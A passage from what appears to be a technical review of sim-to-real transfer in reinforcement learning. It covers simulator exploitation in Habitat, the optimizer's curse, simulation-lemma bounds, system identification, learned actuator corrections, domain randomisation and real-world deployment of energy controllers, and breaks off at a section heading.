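Exploitation of simulator errors is harder to notice when it looks like skill. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in Habitat, the simulator used for a 2019 indoor navigation competition. A robot is given the distance and direction to a goal and has to reach it by turning or moving forward 25 centimetres at a time. In the paper's tests, a run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal and took no more than 200 actions. A second measure, SPL (success weighted by path length), gives a failed run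 0 and scores a successful run higher the closer its route is to the shortest possible one.

When a simulated robot in Habitat drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many game engines do this because it makes steering smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through the wall. A policy could therefore cut a corner by driving into it, and get credit for a route that no robot could take. This doesn't work on the real robot, because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

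To find out how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues ran the same tests in simulation and reality. They trained nine policies with different sensors and training settings, each for 500 million steps. They arranged cardboard obstacles into three layouts in a laboratory room, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, in both the real room and its simulated copy. That made 810 runs, and the 405 in the real room took about 40 hours.

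Under the competition's settings, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success across the nine policies was only 0.18. For success weighted by path length (SPL), it was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in a different order in simulation and reality.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted the real results, trying sliding on and off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had sliding off and no movement error. The competition had also used no movement error, so only sliding changed among these settings. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5.

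Averaging the SPL results in the laboratory room shows how sliding affected the scores:

| Policies | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With sliding on, the simulator overstated the real performance of the first group by 0.16 and of the second by 0.08. With sliding off, it slightly understated both. Kadian and colleagues write that policies relying on sliding fail disastrously on real robots, but the three trained with it did no worse on average than the other six. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, because the six had also trained with movement errors, and one of them scored highest of all on the real robot, at 0.74. The experiment shows more clearly that the exploit ruined the simulator as a test of which policy was better.

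The improved correlations are probably slightly too high, since Kadian and colleagues chose the settings and measured the correlation on the same nine policies in one room. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) accepted the diagnosis and switched sliding off so that its robots could not exploit it.

### Why the best-looking policy looks too good

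A simulator doesn't need a dramatic bug to mislead. Suppose it scores 1,000 policies that are all equally good in reality, and each score is off by an independent random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are correct on average, but the policy with the highest score is the one with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected value of the largest of $n$ errors is

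$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i \epsilon_i] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. For 1,000 policies this comes to 3.24, so the winner appears about 3.2 better than it is.

| Policies compared | Expected overstatement of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
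| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that it occurs even when the errors average zero, because selection favours the positive ones.

Real policies differ in quality, so choosing the one that looks best usually brings some true improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that divides the chosen policy's apparent lead over the average policy into a true part and an illusory part, in proportion to the variance of the true qualities and the variance of the errors. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 policies appears 4.6 better than average but is really 2.3 better. With a less accurate simulator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, the chosen policy looks even better, at 10.2 above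 average, but is actually worse, at only 1.0 above average.

The errors are also unlikely to be the same size everywhere. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design aircraft wings, scores designs with a fast approximate model of the airflow. The model's errors vary most for wings unlike those in its training data, and the search for better designs leads to such wings. Similarly, engineers tend to check a building simulator against records of ordinary operation, while training is meant to find a better way to run the building.

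The similar policies compared during training share many of the simulator's errors, and an error that raises every score equally doesn't change which policy scores highest. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, using 45 policies for each of two robot tasks, running and walking. A standard physics program stood in for reality, and a neural network trained on its data served as the simulator. The network ranked the policies much as the physics program did, with rank correlations of 0.96 for running and 0.80 for walking.

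Ariq and Ahmad also measured how much real performance they lost by choosing the policy the network ranked highest instead of the best one. For walking, the loss grew from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale when they went from 8 to 32 candidates, as the optimizer's curse predicts. For running, where the ranking was nearly perfect, the loss was tiny and shrank further with more candidates.

They then trained ten of the policies for each task a little longer inside the network. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for running and 29 for walking, which are large drops given that the original policies' returns ranged from 40 to 116 and from 24 to 171. Predicted returns didn't rise on average, so further training in a flawed simulator can evidently make a policy worse even when the simulator predicts no improvement.

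### How large the gap can get

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's simulated return can be from its real one. Recent papers credit it to Kearns and Singh (2002). For any policy $\pi$,

$$\left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The left side is the performance gap, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Both environments start from the same distribution of states, and every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The term $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference between the simulated and real rewards over all states and actions.

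The largest error in the transitions, $\varepsilon_P$, is measured by total variation distance, which is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system give to any set of next states. If $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.001, the two could run side by side and diverge with a probability of at most one in 1,000 at each step.

To derive the lemma, let $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and $V_{\text{real}}(s)$ be the returns that the policy can expect from state $s$ in each environment. Each equals the reward for the present step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state $s'$. Subtracting one from the other, and then adding and subtracting the value that the simulator would give to the real next state, yields

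$$V_{\text{real}}(s) - V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\,b(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}}\big[V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]\Big]$$

$$b(s,a) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{real}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}} + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}}\big[V_{\text{sim}}(s')\big]\Big)$$

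The term $b$ is the error from a single step. Its reward part is at most $\varepsilon_R$. The value $V_{\text{sim}}$ always lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a probability of $\varepsilon_P$ from one set of next states to another changes its average by at most $\varepsilon_P R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The rest of the first equation is the same difference one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference, in either direction, for any state, then

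$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\,\Delta$$

Moving $\gamma\Delta$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the lemma. The second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a wrong transition affects every reward that follows it, whereas a wrong reward counts only once.

With $R_{\max}$ = 1 and correct rewards, the bound depends heavily on the horizon:

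| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Bound for $\varepsilon_P$ = 0.001 | Bound for $\varepsilon_P$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 99 |

At $\gamma$ = 0.99, a transition error of one in 1,000 allows a gap of about 10 between returns that range from 0 to 100. An error of one in 100 raises the bound to about 99, which is useless because two such returns can't differ by more than 100 anyway.

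The lemma also limits how far the policy that scores best in the simulator can fall behind the policy that is best in reality. Suppose the lemma bounds the gap between a policy's simulated and real scores by $B$. The truly best policy scores at most $B$ lower in the simulator than in reality, and the simulator's best policy scores at least as well there. That policy then loses at most $B$ when it is used in reality. *CyberWorld* (2026) uses this argument to show that it ends up at most $2B$ behind the truly best policy, or about 20 points for an error of 0.001.

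*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that Lobel and Parr (2024) proved how tight the bounds on the effect of simulator error can be, so better mathematics won't remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses their sharper bound to calculate how badly a simulator can misrank two policies. For a horizon of 100 steps and an error of 0.001, one policy can't lead by more than 9.0 points in simulation while trailing by more than 9.0 in reality. For an error of 0.01, that limit rises to about 50.

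The same paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, a simulator must rank some pair of them in the opposite order from reality, unless it gives every policy the same score or ranks them all exactly as reality does. This is true even among nearly optimal policies. The reversal may be too small to matter, and an engineer can only hope to keep it small.

Total variation distance is also a poor measure for small numerical errors. In the leakier version of the heated room, the simulator's prediction is an eighth of a degree off after one step without heating. The predicted and real temperatures are different states, so the distance is already 1, its maximum. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version of the lemma that measures the error in degrees instead. For a policy that always takes the same action, and with a correct reward formula, it becomes

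$$\left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,L_r\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_f)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest one-step error, 0.125 °C for temperatures up to 20 °C. $L_r$ is how much the reward changes per degree, €0.025 per step with a comfort weight of €0.10 per degree-hour. $L_f$ is the share of a temperature difference that remains after one step in the real room, 0.969.

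With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the simulator predicts a return of −€10.00 for the policy that supplies a constant 4 kW. The real room cools towards 16 °C, and the actual return is −€17.56. The gap of €7.56 equals the bound, and it means that an error that looks negligible after one step has made the cost about three-quarters higher than predicted.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

The lemma uses the largest error anywhere, which engineers can rarely measure. They usually check a simulator's average error on recorded data. Ariq and Ahmad give an exact formula that shows why the average can mislead:

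$$J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[b(s,a)\big]$$

The term $b$ is the one-step error from the derivation, and $d^{\pi}$ is how often the new policy reaches each state and action in the real system, with later visits discounted. Recorded data instead average the errors over the situations that the old controller reached. *Memphis* (2026), which builds a simulated task for AI agents, concludes that the simulator has to be accurate in the situations that the particular agent reaches.

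The mistyped efficiency table shows how different the two averages can be. At full power, the simulated heat pump uses 1.5 kW and the real one uses 2.4 kW. If the old controller ran at full power 1% of the time, the simulator would underestimate the recorded electricity use by about 0.7%, which most engineers would be very happy with. The new policy runs at full power two-thirds of the time, and the real electricity bill is 60% higher than predicted.

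More data would expose that error, but Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* that the problem can persist even with good data. Engineers fit a simulator to predict well, then train a policy in it to earn high reward. The simulator that predicts best is generally not the best one for training the policy. Anand and colleagues call this objective mismatch. It matters most when outcomes are random and the reward has thresholds or depends on prices.

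For example, a simulator that predicts a single next temperature and is fitted to minimise squared error will predict the average, leaving out random swings in the weather. The average is the most accurate single prediction, but if the comfort penalty is linear, a policy trained in this simulator keeps no margin above 20 °C, so the real room is often too cold.

An inaccurate simulator can also produce a good policy. Anand and colleagues trained a policy to stabilise a small four-rotor drone, using a second copy of the simulator as the real world. The training copy started with half the drone's true mass, and its policy settled in the wrong place. They then adjusted the simulated mass and length to improve the policy's performance in the "real" copy rather than to match the drone. The final mass was still wrong but gave nearly optimal flight. This small, entirely simulated example shows that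 matching the drone and improving the policy can be different goals. It doesn't show how much they differ on hardware.

Running the policy on the real system reveals only some of the simulator's errors. If the simulator overrates an action, the policy takes it and the disappointing result appears in the data. But the policy never takes an action that the simulator underrates, so the data don't reveal the error. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells out every day. Its records show that everything on the shelves sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too.

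They call the result lock-in and prove that its cost can grow with the square of time. In their example, the simulator correctly favours one action at first, but each time the operator takes it, the untried alternative becomes more profitable by an amount $D$. Eventually the alternative overtakes it. The operator keeps recalibrating the simulator, but only with data on the action already in use, which hasn't changed. If $n$ is the number of periods after the overtaking, the loss compared with the best fixed plan is at least

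$$D\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{D}{4}$$

With $D$ at one cent, that is about €25 after 100 periods and €100 after 200. This is a missed gain rather than exploitation, but it has the same cause, because the policy determines which of the simulator's errors matter and which ones anyone sees.

An industrial heating network shows a pattern that exploitation could explain. The engineers in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* calibrated their simulator until its electricity and gas totals over two days were within 6% and 5% of the measurements. Several of the fitted parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that they were compensating for faults in the model or the measurements. The learned controller then beat the existing rules in simulation and lost to them on the real plant:

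| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rules | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

In both settings, the learned controller frequently switched the heat storage between charging and discharging. Matching two-day energy totals is a weak test of whether the simulator handles such switching correctly. But the engineers didn't trace the reversal to any particular error, and the real tests lasted only three days each and began from different conditions. To show that training exploited an error, they would have to find the error, correct it in the simulator and check whether the learned controller's advantage there disappears.

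## Which methods help a policy transfer, and what do they cost?

An engineer who finds an error in a simulator can correct it, but more often the engineer knows only that simulation and reality differ. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the remedies into methods that reduce this reality gap by improving the simulator and methods that train a policy to cope with it. Both kinds require extra measurements or computing time, or reduce performance, and a method that suits a robot may be impractical in a building.

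### Fitting the simulator's parameters

System identification keeps the simulator's equations and adjusts their parameters $\theta$ until the simulator reproduces measurements of the real system. In the basic version, the engineer records a sequence of actions and states, replays the actions in the simulator from the same starting state, and minimises the difference:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \big\| s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) \big\|^2$$

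A close match doesn't prove the parameters are right, because different values can produce the same data. Suppose the only recording of the heated room shows it cooling overnight with the heating off. The cooling curve depends on the product $RC$, which is 10 hours. A room with $R$ = 5 K/kW and $C$ = 2 kWh/K fits perfectly, and so does one with $R$ = 4 and $C$ = 2.5. But when it is 0 °C outside, holding 20 °C takes 4 kW of heat in the first room and 5 kW in the second, so the second room's predicted bill is 25% higher. Recording more such nights won't distinguish the two rooms, but heating at 6 kW for 15 minutes from 20 °C will, because it warms the first by 0.25 °C and the second by 0.10 °C.

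Some ambiguities are harmless. If the engineer measures the heat pump's electricity but not its heat, she can't distinguish a room with $R$ = 5, $C$ = 2 and a coefficient of performance of 3 from one with $R$ = 6.25, $C$ = 1.6 and a coefficient of 2.4. Both versions predict the same temperature and bill for any electrical command, so a policy trained in either works equally well. The difference matters only if something else heats the room. Four visitors, each giving off 0.1 kW, would eventually warm it by 2 °C in the first version and 2.5 °C in the second.

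Replaying actions works poorly for walking robots, since a tiny difference in starting position soon puts the simulated robot in a different phase of its stride. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, therefore compare measurements without regard to their order in time. They run the same policy on the robot and in the simulator, sort the values of each joint's position, speed and command, and average the differences between real and simulated values of equal rank. A search algorithm then looks for simulator parameters that make this average small. The method needs only the robot's own joint sensors, whereas matching the full motion usually requires a motion-capture system.

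They tested it with a second simulator in place of the real robot, so they knew the true values of the six parameters to be recovered, which were the friction and motor inertia of the hip, thigh and calf joints. With perfect data, every method came close. With heavy random noise on the motor torques and badly synchronised recordings, the average error was 19% for the sorted comparison, 86% for a direct comparison of joint readings over time, and 38% for a comparison with access to the body's exact position. Calf friction had the largest errors, at 47%, 363% and 179% respectively. It was the smallest of the three friction values, so the noise may have masked its effect on the motion.

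A more basic limitation is that fitting can only adjust parameters in the simulator's equations. When Dao and Fern attached a virtual spring to one leg in the second simulator, no combination of friction and inertia values could reproduce its effect. Policies trained further in the fitted simulator did far worse than the policy they started from.

### Learning what the equations leave out

A neural network can model the part of the physics that nobody knows how to write as equations. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Each of its 12 joints has a motor that acts through a spring, and the torque that reaches the leg depends on friction, delays and the motor's control software.

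The researchers moved the legs in wave patterns of varying speed and size, pushed the robot by hand, and recorded the joints for less than four minutes. Recording 12 identical joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the commanded position, measured at the current moment and two earlier ones, spaced 0.01 seconds apart. Conventional equations still calculated how the body moved and touched the ground.

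The network's average torque error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor that delivers any commanded torque instantly. On data from the finished walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74, presumably because those policies moved the joints in ways the wave patterns had not covered. Policies trained with the network walked on the real robot, and one of them ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% above ANYmal's previous record. Policies trained with the ideal motor fell before completing a step, as did policies trained with a hand-built motor model that the researchers had tuned for more than a week.

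This actuator network needs torque measurements, which many robots can't supply. Newer methods learn from the robot's motion instead. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, train a network $\Delta$ that changes the action before it enters the simulator:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The researchers first run a simulator-trained policy on the real robot and record it with motion capture. They then place the simulated robot in a recorded state and apply the recorded action plus a correction from a network. The network is rewarded for bringing the simulated robot close to where the real one went, and penalized for large corrections. Finally, the researchers freeze the network, continue training the policy in the corrected simulator, and run the policy on the real robot without the network.

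The correction is used only in the simulator and is left out when the policy runs on the real system. Suppose the real heat pump delivers 10% less heat than the controller orders. The correction learns to subtract 10% from every order in the simulator, so a policy trained there learns to order 4.44 kW when it needs 4 kW. In the real house, the heat pump itself delivers 10% less, so applying the correction there too would subtract the 10% twice.

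Gao and colleagues first compared the method with others by adjusting one simulator to imitate another. The table shows the average distance between the robot's body parts and their recorded positions when the adjusted simulator replayed recorded actions.

| Method | Error after 0.25 s | Error after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted parameters | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm |
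| Learned correction to the next state | 24.4 mm | 68.1 mm |
| Learned correction to the action | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm |

The methods differ little over a quarter of a second, so a short test would not have shown the advantage of correcting the action. A correction to the next state can put the robot in any state, including physically impossible ones, and its errors build up, whereas a correction to the action still passes through the simulator's physics.

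On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the average tracking error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a motion that was not in the correction's training data. The hardware test compared the policy only with its earlier version, so it doesn't show how well parameter fitting would have worked. During data collection, the agile motions overheated the motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, so Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

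*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the data needed by restricting what the correction can learn. Each joint's correction depends only on that joint's tracking error and speed over the last 60 milliseconds, and joints with the same motor share one network. The networks learned from six and a half minutes of ordinary walking, without motion capture or torque sensors.

Starting each replay with the right force on the feet was difficult. In Fey and colleagues' simulator, the feet press slightly into the ground, and raising the robot by 2 millimetres halves the force on them. If a replay starts with the wrong force, the network learns to compensate for the bad start rather than for the motors. They therefore trained separate networks that use the robot's joint and motion sensors to estimate which simulated foot position reproduces the real force. In a test between two simulators,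 97% of policy runs then lasted 20 seconds without a fall, up from 50%.

On the real G1, the policy trained in the corrected simulator used 20% less torque when running at the same speed and applied commanded forces with 43% less error. At a commanded 3 metres per second, the comparison policy overheated the motors within seconds, while the new one kept running. The same walking data also improved jumping, which partly addresses the concern in *TAM* (2026) that such corrections are usually tied to one policy or task and may need new data for another. The correction doesn't cover changes in motor temperature or interactions between joints.

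Learned corrections are a poor choice if the equations are already right. When Dao and Fern's two simulators differed only in friction and motor inertia, fitting those six parameters recovered nearly all the lost performance, while the best learned corrections did not help. With the spring, the result reversed, and the best corrections nearly closed the performance gap. Corrections trained to match only one step at a time sometimes made the policy worse, because small errors accumulated over longer runs.

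| Study | Data from the real robot | Extra sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | Under 4 minutes | Joint torque |
| Gao and colleagues | 100 recorded motions | Motion capture |
| Dao and Fern | Under 5 minutes | None |
| Fey and colleagues | 6.5 minutes | None |

### Training across a range of simulators

Domain randomisation takes the opposite approach. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, the simulator draws new values for every episode, and training maximises the average return:

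$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of parameters, and $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in the simulator with parameters $\theta$. The method needs no data from the real system, although data can help in choosing the ranges. The name comes from computer vision work by Tobin and colleagues (2017), who varied the textures, lighting and camera positions in simulated images so that a network trained on them could locate real objects. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation (2019) removed some of the guesswork in choosing ranges. Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as starting with narrow ranges and widening them as the policy succeeds.

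The cost of a wide range is easy to calculate for the heated room. Suppose the thermometer may have a constant error, the policy acts only on the current reading, and each degree below 20 °C costs €0.10 per hour. Training draws the error evenly from a range centred on zero. The best policy aims for a reading just far enough above 20 °C that the room is too cold in a fifth of the simulated houses, by the same rule that set the safety margin for random disturbances. The last two columns give the hourly cost, including the comfort penalty, in two real houses.

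| Error range in training | Target reading | Exact thermometer | Thermometer reads 1 K too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 °C | 40.0 cents | 48.0 cents |
| ±0.5 K | 20.3 °C | 40.6 cents | 45.6 cents |
| ±2 K | 21.2 °C | 42.4 cents | 40.4 cents |
| ±4 K | 22.4 °C | 44.8 cents | 42.8 cents |

Training with thermometer errors of up to 2 K adds 2.4 cents an hour to the cost in the house with an exact thermometer and saves 7.6 cents an hour in the house with an inaccurate one. Doubling the range to 4 K raises the cost in both houses, and would save money only in a house with a much larger thermometer error.

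An engineer who cares most about the worst house can use a different objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\theta\in\Theta} J_\theta(\pi)$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of parameters considered possible. Suppose the thermometer is exact in nine simulated houses out of ten and reads 2 K too high in the tenth. Warming every house by one degree costs 2 cents an hour and saves a 10-cent penalty in only one house in ten, so the policy with the best average adds no margin. It costs 40 cents an hour in nine houses and 56 in the tenth. The worst-case policy aims for 21.6 °C and costs 43.2 cents in all ten. It has the higher average cost, 43.2 cents compared with 41.6, and its behaviour depends entirely on the most extreme house that the engineer chose to include.

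A policy can avoid some of this compromise if its recent observations reveal the hidden parameter, as with Rapid Motor Adaptation. It would still be unprepared for a mechanism missing from its training, such as Dao and Fern's spring.

Badly chosen ranges can hurt performance, as an early test on a simulated building shows. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for a five-zone building in a simulator with hourly steps, then tested them with 15-minute steps, as a stand-in for reality, in ordinary weather and five kinds of extreme weather. In the finer simulation, reward fell by 8.5% for the ordinary controller and by about 7% for one trained on random weather, but the ordinary controller still had the higher reward in both simulations. Jang and colleagues suspect that drawing temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine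 independently produced weather too unrealistic to learn from.

The paper's own method chooses the weather more carefully. It repeats the critic's estimate of the return with random parts of the network switched off and treats disagreement between the estimates as uncertainty. It then shifts the weather towards conditions where uncertainty is greater, with a penalty for moving too far from normal. It also returns to weather in which the critic made large errors. The resulting controller lost only 3.1% in the finer simulation and earned the highest reward. However, moving to a finer time step is a milder test than moving to a real building, which has faulty sensors and unpredictable occupants.

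### Many buildings instead of one digital twin

Randomisation can vary the building itself, as well as the uncertain parameters of one building. The usual alternative is a digital twin, a simulator calibrated to one building. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) argue that making a twin for every building is too much work, and that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to another. They generated 6,000 simulated buildings of six types, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices, so that researchers can train a policy on many buildings and test it on others.

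In the main experiment, policies had to hold a constant temperature in 100 houses, with no penalty for energy use. One general policy trained in a new house every episode. A second also received five facts about each house, including its floor area and year of construction. There were also 100 specialist policies, one trained for each test house. The specialists did best by a wide margin, and the general policy with the building facts did better than the one without. Both general policies kept most houses near the target temperature but failed in a few.

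This comparison favours the specialists, because each was tested in the same simulated house it had trained in. That amounts to a perfect digital twin, which no engineer has. The general policies also had much less training per house. Every policy trained for 4 million steps, so the specialists used 400 million in total, while each general policy trained on only about 160 episodes of 90 winter days. Engineers have to choose between a general policy and a specialist trained in a twin with realistic errors, and the experiment doesn't show which would do better.

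Training across buildings also makes the reward harder to design. In the heated room, the comfort weight needed to make heating worthwhile depended on the insulation. Taboga and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by dividing each building's energy use by that of a conventional controller in the same type of building and climate. But a high energy weight barely changed the temperatures in a medium-sized office, while in a small office it led the policy to switch the system off.

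Buildings also differ in how many rooms and devices they have, which an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of inputs can't handle. Taboga and colleagues therefore trained one policy that processes each room and device separately and then combines the information. It learned from four types of building and, in tests that involved no real buildings, held the temperature better than the conventional controller in some of 20 unseen types.

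### Learning on the real system

Fine-tuning continues training a simulator-trained policy on the real system, so the objective becomes the real return $J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)$. In principle this removes the reality gap. Dai and colleagues adapted a two-legged robot to a heavy load with about half an hour of real data.

The first problem is time. Fine-tuning Manjavacas and colleagues' heating controller in the real house for 1% of the time it trained in simulation would take two winters. Real results are also noisy. Suppose the weather makes a house's daily heating cost vary by 10% around its average. To distinguish two policies whose average costs differ by 2%, an engineer would have to run each for about 200 days, longer than the heating season.

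Fine-tuning also brings back the dangers of trial and error that simulators are meant to avoid. Even running a fixed policy can damage hardware, as it did to two robots in ASAP. The reward may also be impossible to calculate outside the simulator. Dao and Fern's simulator scored their robot partly on its exact body speed, which the real robot couldn't measure, so they measured where it ended up instead. A policy can also get worse in situations missing from the new data. For instance, a heating controller fine-tuned only on mild spring days may lose some of what it learned about cold nights.

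One compromise is to train on real and simulated data together. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method by Niu and colleagues that lowers the estimated value of simulated actions when their results differ from the real data, so the policy is less likely to exploit them. Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this method makes limited use of the simulated data and does not measure the overall sim-to-real gap. Their alternative learns a common representation of both environments, but they tested it only in simulation.

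### Accuracy, robustness or more data?

Researchers disagree about which of these deserves the most effort. *World Translation* (2026) criticises both standard methods. It argues that randomisation gives up the best possible policy and that system identification can't represent anything outside the chosen equations.

The best evidence for making the simulator accurate comes from fast or forceful movement. ANYmal's policies couldn't take a step without a good motor model. In Fey and colleagues' experiments, policies trained in the corrected simulator without randomised robot parameters did better than policies trained in the uncorrected simulator with them. So for running and pushing, correcting the simulated motors helped more than preparing the policy for many possible motors. Nobody tested the two together on the robot, so a small amount of randomisation might have improved the corrected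 policies further. Both groups of policies still trained with varied terrain, friction and pushes.

Robustness is useful because real systems change after engineers measure them. Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies for more than three months without retraining. In that time the robot wore down, its weight changed by about 2 kilograms, and it received a new joint drive with a spring three times as stiff. The actuator network had learned from the old drives. Training had included 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions, which may explain why the policies coped, but the researchers did not compare them with policies trained on a single version.

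A more accurate simulator is also not always more useful. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a model accurate only near high-scoring behaviour led to better control than one equally accurate everywhere. In another experiment, simulator parameters chosen for the resulting controller's performance worked better than the most probable values. These results suggest concentrating measurements on the situations that a good policy will reach.

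The argument for real data is hard to separate from the other two, because the learned corrections depend on real data. A few minutes of data can be used to correct the simulator or to train the policy directly. Correcting the simulator has the advantage that the policy can then practise for millions of steps in situations the recording never covered. But the robot needs a policy that already works reasonably well before it can be recorded. Gao and colleagues and Fey and colleagues both used domain randomisation to train the policies that collected their data. For robots, then, a sensible order is to train with randomisation, record the robot, correct the simulator and train again.

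That order is harder to follow in a building. ANYmal produced a million samples in under four minutes, but a building that records its state every five minutes would need nine and a half years to collect as many. A large neural correction is therefore unrealistic for most buildings. A model with a few parameters is more practical, provided the engineer varies the heating during the measurements and then randomises whatever the data leave uncertain.

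## What has happened when learned controllers ran real energy systems?

Most learned controllers for energy systems have never run outside simulation. The newest count, in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026), covers 28 studies of cooling control or job scheduling in data centres. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation or on recorded data. Five reached real equipment, two on a test installation or in a field trial and three (11%) in a working data centre. The other five had no controller in operation. For buildings, the paper cites a 2024 review in which under a quarter of reinforcement learning studies had reached a real building.

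These shares are approximate. One person classified the data-centre studies from their abstracts, and resampling the 28 studies gives a range of 46% to 82% for the simulation-only share. The count also covers every kind of control method. The production evidence that Ullah and colleagues cite includes a neural network that predicts a facility's efficiency, a system that uses similar predictions to tune cooling, and a scheduler that delays flexible computing jobs until electricity is cleaner. They don't describe any of these as reinforcement learning, so its share in production may be even lower. However, companies leave many of their results unpublished.

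Relying on abstracts can also inflate such a count. Fonseca, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data*, trained controllers for four homes with solar panels, batteries and car chargers. The abstract reports a 9% lower daily peak and 5% lower energy costs in a "real-world operational" community. The body of the paper explains that the data came from the homes but the results are "still in simulation", so no learned controller charged a real car or battery. The data did include real complications, such as a car owner who announces an 8 a.m. departure and leaves at another time.

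Most trials on real systems before 2022 were small. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists trials in one room of an office building, on one floor of another, and on the hot water systems of 20 houses. Fonseca and colleagues describe two more. In a single-family test house, a policy trained in simulation kept the rooms comfortable and reduced energy use. In a three-storey university building, engineers periodically retrained the policy on new data.

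### An occupied house in Madrid

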